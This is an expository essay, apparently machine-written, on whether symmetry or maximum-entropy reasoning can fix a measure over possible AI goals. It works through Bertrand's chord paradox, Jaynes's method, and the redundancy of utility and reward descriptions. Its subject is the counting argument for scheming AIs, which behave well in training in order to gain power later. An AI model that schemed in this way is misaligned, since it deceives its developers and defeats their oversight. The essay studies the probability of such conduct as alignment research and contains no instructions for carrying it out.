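# Symmetry and maximum-entropy arguments for a privileged measure over goals

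## Why counting possible goals requires a measure

A measure over goals is a rule that gives every set of possible goals a size. If the total size is one, the measure is a probability distribution, and the size of a set is the probability that a goal falls inside it. Any argument based on the share of possible goals that would make an AI dangerous needs a measure. Many measures are available, and they give different shares. A privileged measure would be one that reason, or the structure of the problem, singles out. Two methods from probability theory could be used to look for one. The first requires the measure to respect every symmetry of the problem, and the second picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the available information. The physicist E. T. Jaynes championed both for problems unrelated to AI.

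### The counting argument for scheming

A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training as a means to some later goal of its own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, narrows this to AIs that perform well in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He put the chance of getting one at about 25%, on the assumption that developers train a goal-directed AI, somewhat better than humans and aware of its own situation, with the standard methods of the time. He called this a number from his gut. Much of it comes from a counting argument, an inference from "more possible goals lead to scheming" to "training will probably produce a schemer". In outline:

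1. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly in training.
2. A schemer can score highly with almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to serve it.
3. So among the AIs that score highly, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, then, training should be expected to select a schemer.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer has to value the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, and it will still collect the coins because doing well now helps it get what it wants later.

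Carlsmith calls the direct step from 3 to 4 the strict counting argument, but he does not rely on it. On its most natural reading, the step treats training as a random draw in which every high-scoring model has the same chance. But training may favour one class of models over another. Similarly, if we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, we cannot reliably infer where he ate from the fact that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. In a toy calculation with an invented ratio, Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, so a uniform draw is almost certain to land on a schemer. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 such steps cancel this advantage, and 100 steps is not many in a very large training run.

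He is persuaded by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score highly, so without a strong explanation of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantive weight. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal". The number of goals still matters in it. He would not give similar weight to the idea that an AI performs well because it wants the laboratory staff to get raises, since so few goals would lead an AI to want that.

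The informal version of the counting argument also needs at least a rough measure, because "lots of ways" is a claim about size. That claim could still hold if people disagreed only mildly about how to weight goals, but the disagreement can be large even for very simple goals.

### What "more" means for infinitely many goals

An agent's goals are usually represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, meaning each final state of the world over which the agent has preferences. The agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Suppose an agent assigns 10 to one outcome, 4 to a second and 0 to a third. It would choose the second for certain over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the first and a two-in-three chance of the third, because the gamble's expected utility is only about 3.3. If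 it assigned 3 to the second outcome instead, it would choose the gamble. Utilities can take any value on a continuous scale, so even three outcomes allow infinitely many utility functions.

Counting can't distinguish a short interval of numbers from a long one. Doubling each number between 0 and 1/2 pairs it with exactly one number between 0 and 1, with none left over, so by the ordinary test of pairing things off, the two intervals have equally many members. The first is half as long, but length is already a measure. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals seems infinite in a way that calls for an actual measure, and that he uses "count" as a loose stand-in for one.

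The standard axioms of probability do not supply the missing rule. They require that no set has negative probability, that the whole space has probability one, and that the probabilities of sets with no members in common add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that the axioms leave the initial assignment open, apart from giving one to the whole space and zero to the empty set. Giving every goal the same probability does not supply the rule either. On a continuous scale, each goal can have probability zero, but that does not settle the probability of a range of goals. On an endless list (goal 1, goal 2, goal 3 and so on), equal probabilities are impossible if they must add up over the whole list, because any positive value would give an infinite total and zero would give a total of zero.

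### One goal, two descriptions

The oldest proposal for choosing a measure is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its name but criticized it. If a prize is behind one of three doors, the principle gives each door a probability of one third, and few people dispute this.

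Now apply it to an AI that cares about two things, human welfare and staples. Put each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the utility of an outcome be

U = w × (human welfare) + (1 − w) × (staples),

where w is the weight on human welfare and lies between 0 and 1. Nothing else about w is available. How probable is it that the AI gives human welfare more than half the weight?

If the weight w is uniform between 0 and 1, so that equal intervals of w have equal probability, the probability that w exceeds one half is 0.50. But w squared also runs from 0 to 1 and describes exactly the same goals, with one value for each. The weight exceeds one half when its square exceeds one quarter, so if w squared is uniform instead, the probability is 0.75. If we assume that the AI schemes whenever w is below one half, this change of notation lowers the probability of scheming from 0.50 to 0.25.

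Squaring w may be contrived, but w itself has natural alternatives. An economist might describe the AI by its exchange rate, w/(1 − w), the amount of staples it would give up for one unit of human welfare. If that rate is uniform between one tenth and ten, the probability that w exceeds one half is about 0.91. If the rate is instead expressed as welfare given up per unit of staples, and is uniform over the same range, the probability is about 0.09, even though both versions cover the same set of goals.

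Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one assigns equal probability to equal ranges of side length, face area or volume.

Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a real computer allows only finitely many settings of a network's parameters, so one could count those. Counting gives a definite answer, but it amounts to choosing a measure that gives every setting equal weight and so weights each goal by the number of settings that produce it. This choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose the AI stored w as a single number in the common 32-bit floating-point format. Storable values are concentrated near zero, and only about one in 127 of those between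 0 and 1 lies above one half. The probability that w exceeds one half would then be about 0.008. The count cannot show whether training treats all settings equally, because that depends on how training works.

In one case in physics, the choice of description turned out to be a matter of fact. If two particles can each be in either of two states and each particle has its own identity, there are four arrangements, and indifference gives a probability of 1/2 that both share a state. If only the number of particles in each state matters, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. Photons follow the count with three arrangements, while electrons follow a different one, in which two of them never share a state. Physicists could not have deduced from their own ignorance which particles follow which count.

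### The charge that indifference is invalid

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use this old difficulty against the case for scheming. They argue that the strict and hazy versions both rest on the principle of indifference, and that the principle is invalid in general. It seems to work for coins and dice only because people build them to land evenly. If we describe a falling die by its orientation in space and treat all final orientations as equally likely, the die should often come to rest on a corner. If we describe any event as "either it happens or it doesn't", the principle gives it a probability of one half. In their parody, the same style of counting wrongly predicts that neural networks will memorise their training data and fail on everything else.

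Belrose and Pope also consider a proposal from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in the order of explanation. If a cube's side length explains its volume, one should be indifferent over side length. Applied to AI, this would justify equal weights over goals only if goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope think an AI learns a collection of habits, and that talk of its goal is a way of summarising them. On that view, one should not spread probability evenly over goals even if Huemer is right.

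The staple-loving AI example shows that the charge is sound against anyone who takes equal weights for granted, but the charge supports less than the essay's title claims. Indifference fails as a general rule, but some particular measure over goals could still have a good justification. The failure of indifference also does not make scheming improbable. The essay's figure of 0.1% or less needs other support, and the essay tries to support it with what researchers know about the kinds of function that networks tend to learn.

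A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong made the more basic point that "random" has no definite meaning until someone describes the process of selection. The post used Bertrand's paradox, in which three reasonable ways of drawing a random chord of a circle give three different probabilities for the same event, and concluded that no way of drawing the chord is privileged. On this account, counting goals means flattening a complicated mind onto a simpler space, as a mapmaker flattens the globe, and the apparent proportions depend on the projection. The post still allowed that counting arguments give some reason for uncertainty about an AI's goals.

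One commenter objected that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost every space unless somebody builds very specific information into it. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and is open to the same complaint. The reply seems right, since "almost every space" requires a measure over spaces. A better objection is that nobody would have to choose a measure if all those with a serious claim to be correct gave the same result. Applying this would still require knowing which measures have such a claim.

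### What symmetry and entropy offer

Symmetry can rule out some measures. A symmetry group is a set of reversible transformations, closed under combination, that leave a problem the same in every stated respect. Jaynes held that two problems in which a person has the same knowledge should get the same probabilities. It follows that the right measure is invariant, meaning that it gives a set the same size before and after every transformation in the group. Take a roulette wheel about which nothing is known except that it is round. Turning it through any angle changes nothing in that description, and the only probability distribution that every turn leaves unchanged gives equal arcs equal probability. A distribution uniform in the square of the angle is not invariant, because it gives some arcs more probability than others of the same length. For the wheel, at least, symmetry therefore settles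 which description the distribution should be uniform in, a choice that indifference left open.

Maximum entropy is a method for choosing starting probabilities from the information a person has. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, wrote that decision theory would lack satisfactory foundations until it resolved the old problem of arbitrary starting probabilities, and he offered the method as one step towards a solution. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 1.36. The method selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known facts, to avoid assuming more than the facts support. With finitely many possibilities and no further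 facts, it gives equal probabilities, as the principle of indifference does. With an infinite list of possibilities, it needs a further constraint from outside the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory for choosing it.

The symmetries of a roulette wheel are its rotations, but it is much less clear what symmetries a space of goals has. For the AI that weighs welfare against staples, one candidate is the transformation that swaps the two, turning w into 1 − w. A measure invariant under this swap must make a weight above one half as probable as a weight below one half. That rules out a uniform distribution over w², but it leaves infinitely many others. Using the swap also assumes that human welfare and staples are interchangeable for the purposes of the problem, which someone who knows how developers train AIs might well deny. The question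 is therefore whether goals have a natural symmetry group and, if so, what measure it would fix.

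## Jaynes's procedure, worked on Bertrand's chord

The roulette wheel is an easy case because anyone can see its symmetry. Jaynes tried the method on a harder problem, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. A chord is a straight line from one point of a circle to another. If someone draws a chord at random, how probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

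### Three answers to one question

In a circle of radius R, let r be the distance from the centre to a chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle exactly when r is less than R/2. The probability of this depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely, and Bertrand showed that three natural rules give different answers.

Under the distance rule, all values of r between 0 and R are equally likely. Half of that range gives a long chord, so the answer is 1/2.

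Under the endpoint rule, each end of the chord is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is then long if its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability of a long chord is 1/3.

Under the midpoint rule, the middle of the chord is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle when its midpoint falls in a concentric disc with half the radius. That disc has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

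The same problem arose with w and w². The distance rule makes r/R uniform, the midpoint rule makes the square of r/R uniform, and the endpoint rule makes the angle whose sine is r/R uniform, though all three describe the same chords. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) restates the problem with finite sets of equally likely chords, and the paradox survives, so it doesn't depend on having infinitely many chords. For instance, joining every pair among 1,000 equally spaced points on the circle gives 499,500 chords, of which exactly a third are long. A fine grid of midpoints gives a share close to a quarter, and an even grid of distances and directions gives about a half. Counting gives a probability once someone has chosen the set of chords, but the probability depends on which set they choose.

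Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was false, none was correct, and the question was badly posed.

### Indifference between problems

Most later writers took Bertrand's chord problem as a reason to reject the principle of indifference. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, thought this went too far. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell had predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which arrangements of molecules were equally possible, and experiments confirmed the result even where it seemed to contradict common sense. Card players bet money on the judgement that all deals are equally likely. Jaynes argued that a principle with this record needed a better rule for its use.

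Jaynes thought the trouble came from applying indifference to events, because people's intuitions about which events are "equally possible" are unreliable. He proposed applying it to whole problems instead. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size, its position, or the direction the observer faces. If the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these. So every circumstance that the question leaves open gives a condition that the probabilities must satisfy. Most of these conditions are useless, because they concern things that nobody supposed mattered, such as the circle's colour.

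*What makes a probability question well defined, part II*, a forum post sympathetic to Jaynes, explains why his version of indifference blocks the "either it happens or it doesn't" reasoning that Belrose and Pope mocked. If the six faces of a die differ in no stated respect, then the question about rolling a 2 is the same problem as the question about rolling a 3, and both must get the same answer. The six probabilities have to add up to one, so each must be 1/6 rather than one half. For poker, Jaynes observed that nobody states the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the answer has to stay the same under all 52! possible ways of reordering the 52 cards.

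Henri Poincaré had already found that exactly one distribution of random lines in a plane stays the same under rotation and translation. Jaynes thought it understandable that later writers weren't persuaded, because Bertrand never says that the lines have this property, and assuming it would add another intuition about what "random" means. Jaynes instead assumes that the problem has a definite answer and tries to derive the invariance from that.

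### The derivation

Jaynes pictured the random chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. He looked for the density f(r, θ), the probability per unit area that the chord's midpoint lies at distance r from the centre in direction θ.

Each symmetry takes two steps, and the whole method depends on keeping them apart. Suppose that Mr X and Mr Y watch the same tosses from different sides, with an angle α between their lines of sight, and each measures directions from his own. X uses the density f and Y uses the density g. Since they describe the same straws, the two must be related by

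f(r, θ) = g(r, θ − α).

Jaynes calls this the transformation equation, and it holds whether or not there is any symmetry. If a groove in the floor made the straws line up north to south, the equation would still correctly convert X's description into Y's.

The other step is the symmetry equation. Nothing in the statement of the problem tells X's situation from Y's, so the two men know the same things and must assign the same probabilities:

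f(r, θ) = g(r, θ).

This equation would be false if the floor had a groove that both men knew about, because X and Y would be in different positions relative to it and would need different functions. Combining the two equations gives f(r, θ) = f(r, θ − α) for every angle α, so the density cannot depend on direction, and f(r, θ) becomes f(r). This does not yet answer Bertrand's question, because all three rules already meet this condition.

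**Scale.** Draw a smaller circle inside the first with the same centre and radius aR, where a is at most 1. Let h(r) be the density for straws that hit the smaller circle, and let P(a) be the probability that a chord of the large circle has its middle inside the small one. Any straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one and has the same middle point in both. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, the transformation equation is

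h(r) = f(r) / P(a).

The statement of the problem gives no size, so the small circle presents the same problem as the large one, only shrunk. Matching patches of the two circles must then have equal probability. A patch of the small circle has a² times the area of the matching patch of the large one, so the symmetry equation is

a² h(ar) = f(r).

Together they give a² f(ar) = f(r) P(a). Differentiating with respect to a and then setting a = 1 turns this into 2f(r) + r f′(r) = q f(r), where q is a constant. The solutions are powers of r, and after scaling the total probability to one they are

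f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q), with q greater than 0.

Under this formula, the probability that the chord's midpoint lies within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^q, so a long chord has probability (1/2)^q. Setting q = 1 gives the distance rule, and q = 2 gives the midpoint rule.

No value of q gives the endpoint rule. If straws follow the rule on one circle, a third of them make long chords there. Of those that also cross a concentric circle of half the radius, about 48% make long chords on the smaller circle, so the rule can hold for at most one size of circle. Scale invariance rules out the endpoint rule but does not yet rule out the answer 1/3, because q of about 1.58 also gives 1/3, with a different spread of chord lengths.

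**Translation.** Now slide the circle sideways by a distance b and leave the straws where they are. Measure θ from the direction of the slide. A straw whose chord had its middle at distance r from the old centre has one at distance

r′ = |r − b cos θ|

from the new centre. Take any region of the old circle and the straws whose chords have their middles in it. On the new circle, the middles of the same straws' chords fill some other region. Jaynes requires the two regions to have the same probability, because they pick out the same straws, and requires the density to have the same form on both circles, because nobody said where the circle was. With the formula above, this means that r^(q−1) and |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) must have equal integrals over every region. That happens only when the exponent is zero, so q = 1 and

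f(r) = 1 / (2πRr).

The density per unit area rises towards the centre, but there is less area there. The two effects cancel, so every distance is equally likely. The probability of a long chord is 1/2.

The midpoint rule fails because straws distributed according to it are sparse near the centre of one particular circle. Suppose the straws follow the rule on a circle and on all larger circles with the same centre. Then a quarter of the chords on that circle are long, but on a circle of the same size whose centre is one radius away, about 44% are.

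Jaynes noted that translation invariance alone was enough to determine the answer. He still had to check scale invariance, because if the resulting distribution had violated it, the problem would have had no solution.

### Straws on the floor

So far the answer describes a state of knowledge. Jaynes said that two events need not happen equally often just because we have no reason to prefer one over the other, and that a precise machine could toss straws to produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. Yet he predicted that real tosses would agree with his formula. He and Charles E. Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across, then sorting the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten length categories. The results fit the predicted distribution so closely that Jaynes called the value of chi-squared, which measures the gap between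 observed and expected counts, "embarrassingly low".

Although the experiment is small, it can distinguish between the three rules. In 128 tosses, the distance rule predicts about 64 long chords, the endpoint rule 43 and the midpoint rule 32, and chance would rarely hide differences that large.

His reason for expecting this result matters more for other uses of the method. The formula gives the only distribution that stays the same when the circle is moved, so any rain of straws that departs from it must produce different distributions on different circles. Producing such differences reliably takes fine control. A person who cannot even be sure of hitting the circle surely cannot make straws fall one way on it and another way on a circle two inches to the left, so an unskilled thrower will produce the invariant distribution. Strictly, this holds only in the limit of no skill at all, but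 Jaynes thought that even a machine would have difficulty producing a visible departure.

The argument is convincing for straws. If an unskilled tosser scatters them smoothly over an area much larger than the circle, their density hardly changes across the circle, whatever the overall shape of the distribution. Jaynes had tried about a dozen problems without finding a counterexample, and he hoped someone would define a space of all degrees of skill, put a measure on it, and prove that nearly all of that measure leads to the invariant answer. He did not see how to do this. Such a proof would also need a justification for its measure, and the LessWrong commenter who claimed that friendly goals are rare in "almost every" space ran into the same difficulty.

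### The same symmetries with different answers

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, denies that only one distribution has all three symmetries, a claim that even some critics accepted. He derives each of Bertrand's answers from rotation, scale and translation by changing how he imagines someone producing the chord.

For 1/4, he replaces the straws with darts. Each dart carries a straw that can turn about it. Someone throws the dart, and wherever it lands inside the circle is by definition the middle of the chord. They then turn the straw until the dart is in the middle. Rotation and scale work as before and leave q open. Drory parts from Jaynes at translation. When the circle slides and the straw stays put, the middle of the chord becomes a different point on the floor. When the circle slides and the dart stays put, the middle is the same point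 and the chord changes. The condition on the density is then

f(r) = f(r′),

where r and r′ are the distances from the dart to the old and new centres. Only a constant density satisfies it, so q = 2 and the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

For 1/3, Drory departs earlier, at the choice of variables. An experimenter stands at the centre, spins a needle, and walks in the direction it points until reaching the circle. There the experimenter spins the needle again and draws a line along it. Two angles, α and β, describe the result. Angles do not change with scale, and the procedure begins only after someone has fixed the position of the circle, so neither scale nor translation restricts the density. But nobody specified which way the experimenter faced for either spin. Drory takes the two facing directions to be independent, which requires

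f(α, β) = f(α − θ, β − φ)

for all angles θ and φ. The density must be constant, and the probability of a long chord comes out at 1/3.

Drory also describes a version with real sticks, in which someone balances a pointed stick upright on the edge of the circle and lets go. A translation can then compare two circles only if both pass through the point of release, and such a shift amounts to a rotation about that point. The probability of a long chord is again 1/3. In Drory's own trial, the stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 drops, and 123 of those chords (0.339) were long. Jaynes's formula would have predicted about 181. Each man's experiment therefore confirmed his own calculation, and Drory concludes that the straw experiment was never an independent test of Jaynes's analysis, which is itself a mathematical description of tossing straws.

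In the two derivations of 1/3, the claim that the symmetries are "the exact same" is a stretch. Turning the whole circle is one rotation, but the needle argument uses two independent rotations, and the second alone fixes β. The stick argument drops most translations. Someone defending Jaynes could fairly reply that these are different symmetries under the same names. The darts argument is harder to dismiss, because it lets the circle slide anywhere. It differs from Jaynes's argument in holding a point in place rather than a line.

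A letter reproduced on Cut the Knot's *Bertrand's Paradox* page makes a good case for Jaynes, arguing that only his distribution gives a rain of straws that carries no information about where the circle is. The darts and the stick both fail this test, since turning the straw to the correct angle, or standing the stick on the edge, requires knowing where the circle is. This is a good reason to prefer 1/2 if the lines exist independently of the circle. But a person drawing a chord usually knows where the circle is, and Bertrand's wording does not rule this out.

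Other defences appeal to what is natural. Drory reports that Wang and Jackson think everyone imagines random chords as spread evenly over the circle, and that Tissier regards the distance rule as the only one of the three that selects chords directly, while accepting the others as logically valid. Drory answers that an agreed meaning for "random" would only confirm Bertrand's point that the word needs one. The philosopher Donald Gillies gave symmetry a more modest role, as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test. Drory cautions that a scientist might just as well pick another way of producing chords, whose results could confirm a different answer that symmetry arguments would also support. On Drory's view, Jaynes's method cannot choose the procedure for producing chords, but it is useful once someone has fixed one, particularly when that procedure does not choose the variables directly.

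### Did Jaynes change the question?

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel had already reached a similar conclusion in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) by examining the question itself. He distinguishes two ways to defend indifference. One splits Bertrand's question into several clear questions, each with its own answer, and the other, which Jaynes chose, tries to show that the question was clear from the start. But Jaynes's translation step links a chord in one circle to the chord that the same line makes in every other circle it crosses. Tossing straws creates such links, whereas Bertrand asked about any circle, and nothing in his words implies that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses chords in others. On this reading, Jaynes solved a narrower problem, about chords that come from random lines in the plane.

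Swanson (2024) supports him with a formal result. *The Principles of Probability* constructs a system of logic in which the principle of indifference has an exact statement. Applied to Bertrand's chord, the principle requires only that turning the circle make no difference, and every answer from 0 to 1 meets that requirement. The circle's unspecified position adds no further constraint, because if the circle and its chord move together, the chord stays in the same place within the circle. Translation constrains the answer in Jaynes's derivation because the circle moves while the straws, which he added to the problem, stay still.

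One of Shackel's arguments is weaker than the others. He would exclude the midpoint rule because it gives the set of diameters probability zero. It does so because all diameters share one midpoint. But the other two rules also give that set probability zero, so the argument would exclude all three answers. Drory removes the diameters from the problem, and the three answers do not change.

One way to try to avoid choosing a procedure is to average over all of them. Equal weights on Bertrand's three rules would give (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36. Shackel objects that there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to chords, so an average over them needs a measure on that larger collection, and the paradox recurs in choosing that measure. The physicist Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi, who had proposed such an average with Diederik Aerts in 2014, replies to a later version of the objection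 in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026). He cuts the range of possible positions for a straw into equal lengths and considers any weighting of the "ways of tossing" that stays the same when the pieces change places. There are infinitely many such weightings, but he proves that they all have the same average, the uniform distribution, so no further choice is needed at the higher level.

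This reply works only after someone has specified which lengths are equal, and Sassoli de Bianchi proves that too. A distribution on the interval from 0 to 2 that is unchanged by swapping pieces of equal length must be uniform. Squeezing the half from 0 to 1 into the space from 0 to 1/2, and stretching the rest to fill the gap, puts half of the probability in a quarter of the interval, so the distribution is no longer uniform. No distribution is unchanged by both operations, and averaging cannot produce a notion of size unless one has already been assumed.

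He thinks the object itself determines the notion of size. Straight lines in a plane have only one measure, up to a constant factor, that sliding and turning leave unchanged, and it gives 1/2, as Jaynes found. For two pebbles that land independently on the circle, the corresponding measure gives 1/3. For one pebble that lands inside the circle, area gives 1/4. This view keeps Jaynes's mathematics but gives up the claim that Bertrand's words alone determine the answer. That seems to me the right trade-off, because the mathematics is correct for lines and Bertrand's words do not mention lines.

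Shackel remains unpersuaded by the symmetry argument. One chapter of his book on the paradox is called "Symmetry: the Forlorn Hope" (Shackel, 2024), and he now favours a solution that restricts the cases to which the principle of indifference applies. In *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom (2020) find that maximum entropy does no better than symmetry on the chord problem.

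### The procedure in steps

Jaynes's solution to the chord problem suggests the following procedure for goals, illustrated with the AI that divides its concern between human welfare and staples, with weight w on welfare.

1. Say what the possibilities are and give each one a single description. Bertrand's are chords. Here they are goals, and w labels each goal once.

2. Write down everything known that could affect the result. Jaynes insisted on this, since a person who omits a relevant fact has no right to expect the answer to match observation. For an AI, the list should include whatever is known about its training.

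3. For each circumstance still unspecified, write down the transformation that changes it, and say what moves and what stays fixed. Swapping the roles of welfare and staples turns w into 1 − w. The swap needs a reason, because others are always available. Swanson gives a reversible one that exchanges the numbers below 1/3 with those above it, and a distribution that respects this swap puts half its probability below 1/3.

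4. Write the transformation equation. If f is the density of w under one labelling and g is the density under the other, then g(w) = f(1 − w). This is only a conversion between descriptions and holds for any f.

5. Decide whether the two problems are the same in every stated respect. If they are, write the symmetry equation, g(w) = f(w). If developers trained the AI to promote welfare, the problems differ and the procedure stops here for this transformation.

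6. Combine the equations for all the transformations and solve them. The swap alone gives f(w) = f(1 − w), which many densities satisfy. Other problems may have one solution or none, and Jaynes admitted that he could not see how to apply the method to a puzzle about wine and water.

7. Calculate the probability in question under every measure that remains. If the AI schemes whenever w is below 1/2, all of them that give no probability to w = 1/2 exactly give 1/2, and there is no need to choose. If it schemes only when w is below 0.3, they disagree. The uniform density gives 0.3, while symmetric densities that crowd towards the middle or the ends give anything from almost 0 to almost 0.5.

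8. Compare the result with the process that produces the possibilities. Jaynes could toss straws and count. The process that gives an AI its goal is training, so a measure from steps 1 to 7 predicts the outcome only if training is as likely to produce a goal as its swapped counterpart.

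## Stating what a goal is and removing duplicate descriptions

The first step of Jaynes's procedure is to list the possibilities and give each one a single description. This was easy for the AI that weighs human welfare against staples, because each weight w specifies exactly one goal. But the usual notations for goals allow infinitely many descriptions of every goal.

### Utility functions

The earlier agent, with utilities of 10, 4 and 0, chose the second outcome for certain over a gamble worth about 3.3. If we double its utilities, it compares 8 with about 6.7. If we instead add 5 to each of the original utilities, it compares 9 with about 8.3. The agent makes the same choice in each case, and neither change would affect its choices about any other gamble.

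In general, two utility functions u and v give the same preferences over lotteries (gambles with stated probabilities) exactly when

v = au + b,

where a is a positive number and b is any number. A negative a would reverse the preferences.

These duplicates would distort a count of goals. Suppose utilities must be whole numbers from 0 to 10. Then 55 utility functions, from (1, 0, 0) to (10, 9, 9), describe the goal of getting the first outcome with no preference between the other two. Seven describe the same goal as (10, 4, 0), including (5, 2, 0) and its shifted versions. Only one describes the goal given by (10, 3, 0). Giving every utility function the same weight would make the first goal 55 times as probable as the last, purely because of the notation.

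Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, remove duplicates by treating all utility functions that represent the same preferences as a single point. With m outcomes, a utility function is a list of m numbers, or a point in R^m, so the resulting space is a quotient of R^m.

With three outcomes, adding b to every utility doesn't change the goal, so we can subtract the average and keep only lists that sum to zero, which form a plane. Multiplying by a moves a point towards the origin or away from it, so only its direction matters, and the directions in a plane form a circle. The agent with (10, 4, 0) sits at about (0.75, −0.09, −0.66) on a circle of radius one. The circle has six equal arcs, one for each strict ranking of the outcomes, and two outcomes tie at each point where arcs meet. An agent that is indifferent between all three outcomes has no direction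 and stays at the origin, so the space of goals is a circle plus that point. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives total indifference probability zero, on the grounds that such a system effectively has no final goals.

Each goal now has one description, but we still have no measure over goals. Any closed curve that crosses every direction once would represent the goals as well as the circle does. Durand and colleagues also draw the space as six edges of a cube, by setting the worst outcome to −1 and the best to 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest another convention, which sets one chosen outcome to 0 and scales the utilities so that their squares sum to one. If we spread probability evenly along each curve, the chosen outcome ranks second of the three with probability 1/3 on the circle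 and the cube edges, but 1/2 under the last convention. Durand and colleagues single out the even measure on the circle, but only by adding further requirements.

A goal could also take the form of a program that scores outcomes, in which case many programs would name the same goal.

### Reward functions

A utility function over final outcomes leaves out what happens along the way. Researchers who study agents that act over time usually work with a Markov decision process instead. It consists of

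- a set of states and a set of actions
- the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a
- probabilities for the starting state
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each step
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policies have the highest expected total discounted reward. Here the reward function represents the agent's ultimate goal, which may differ from the reward developers use to train it.

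Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that make no difference to various things one might compute from it. Three of these changes matter most. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

R₂ = c R₁.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the process ends. The new reward is

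R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the discounted potential of the state the agent enters is added to the reward, and the potential of the state it leaves is subtracted. Each state's potential is subtracted one step after it is added, so discounting makes the two terms cancel. Over a whole history, only the potential of the starting state remains, and no choice can affect that.

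The third change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every s and a,

where E is the average over next states S′, weighted by their probabilities. Steps that cannot happen may have any reward at all.

As an example of shaping, suppose a robot can drive straight to a customer for a reward of 5, or stop at a charging station on the way. Reaching the station gives 2, and going on to the customer gives 4. With γ = 0.9, the route with the stop is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so the robot stops at the station. If the station has a potential of −10 and everywhere else has a potential of zero, reaching the station gives 2 − 9 = −7, and going on to the customer gives 4 + 10 = 14. The route is worth −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6, as before.

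The two rewards are duplicates only at that discount rate. If γ falls to 0.8, the route with the stop is worth 5.2 under the original reward and 4.2 under the shaped one. The robot with the original reward still stops at the station, but the one with the shaped reward drives straight to the customer. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state example to show why even a small change in discounting can make rewards that looked the same lead to different behavior.

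Changes to the environment can do this too. In another of their examples, a robot moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two right-hand diagonals, and its other moves slip in the same way. Reward A gives 1 for any rightward step and −1 for any leftward step. Reward B gives −1 for a step directly right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the floor dries and the robot always lands where it aims, it goes right under A and left under B.

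Whether two rewards count as the same also depends on what one computes from them. For a fixed environment and discount rate, the main results of the two papers are as follows.

| What one computes | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
| The ranking of all policies | Potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution |
| The best policies only | All of these, plus any other change that leaves the same actions best in every state |
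| The policy of an agent that chooses partly at random but favours better actions | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | Positive scaling, shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and changes to steps that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | Only changes to steps that cannot happen |

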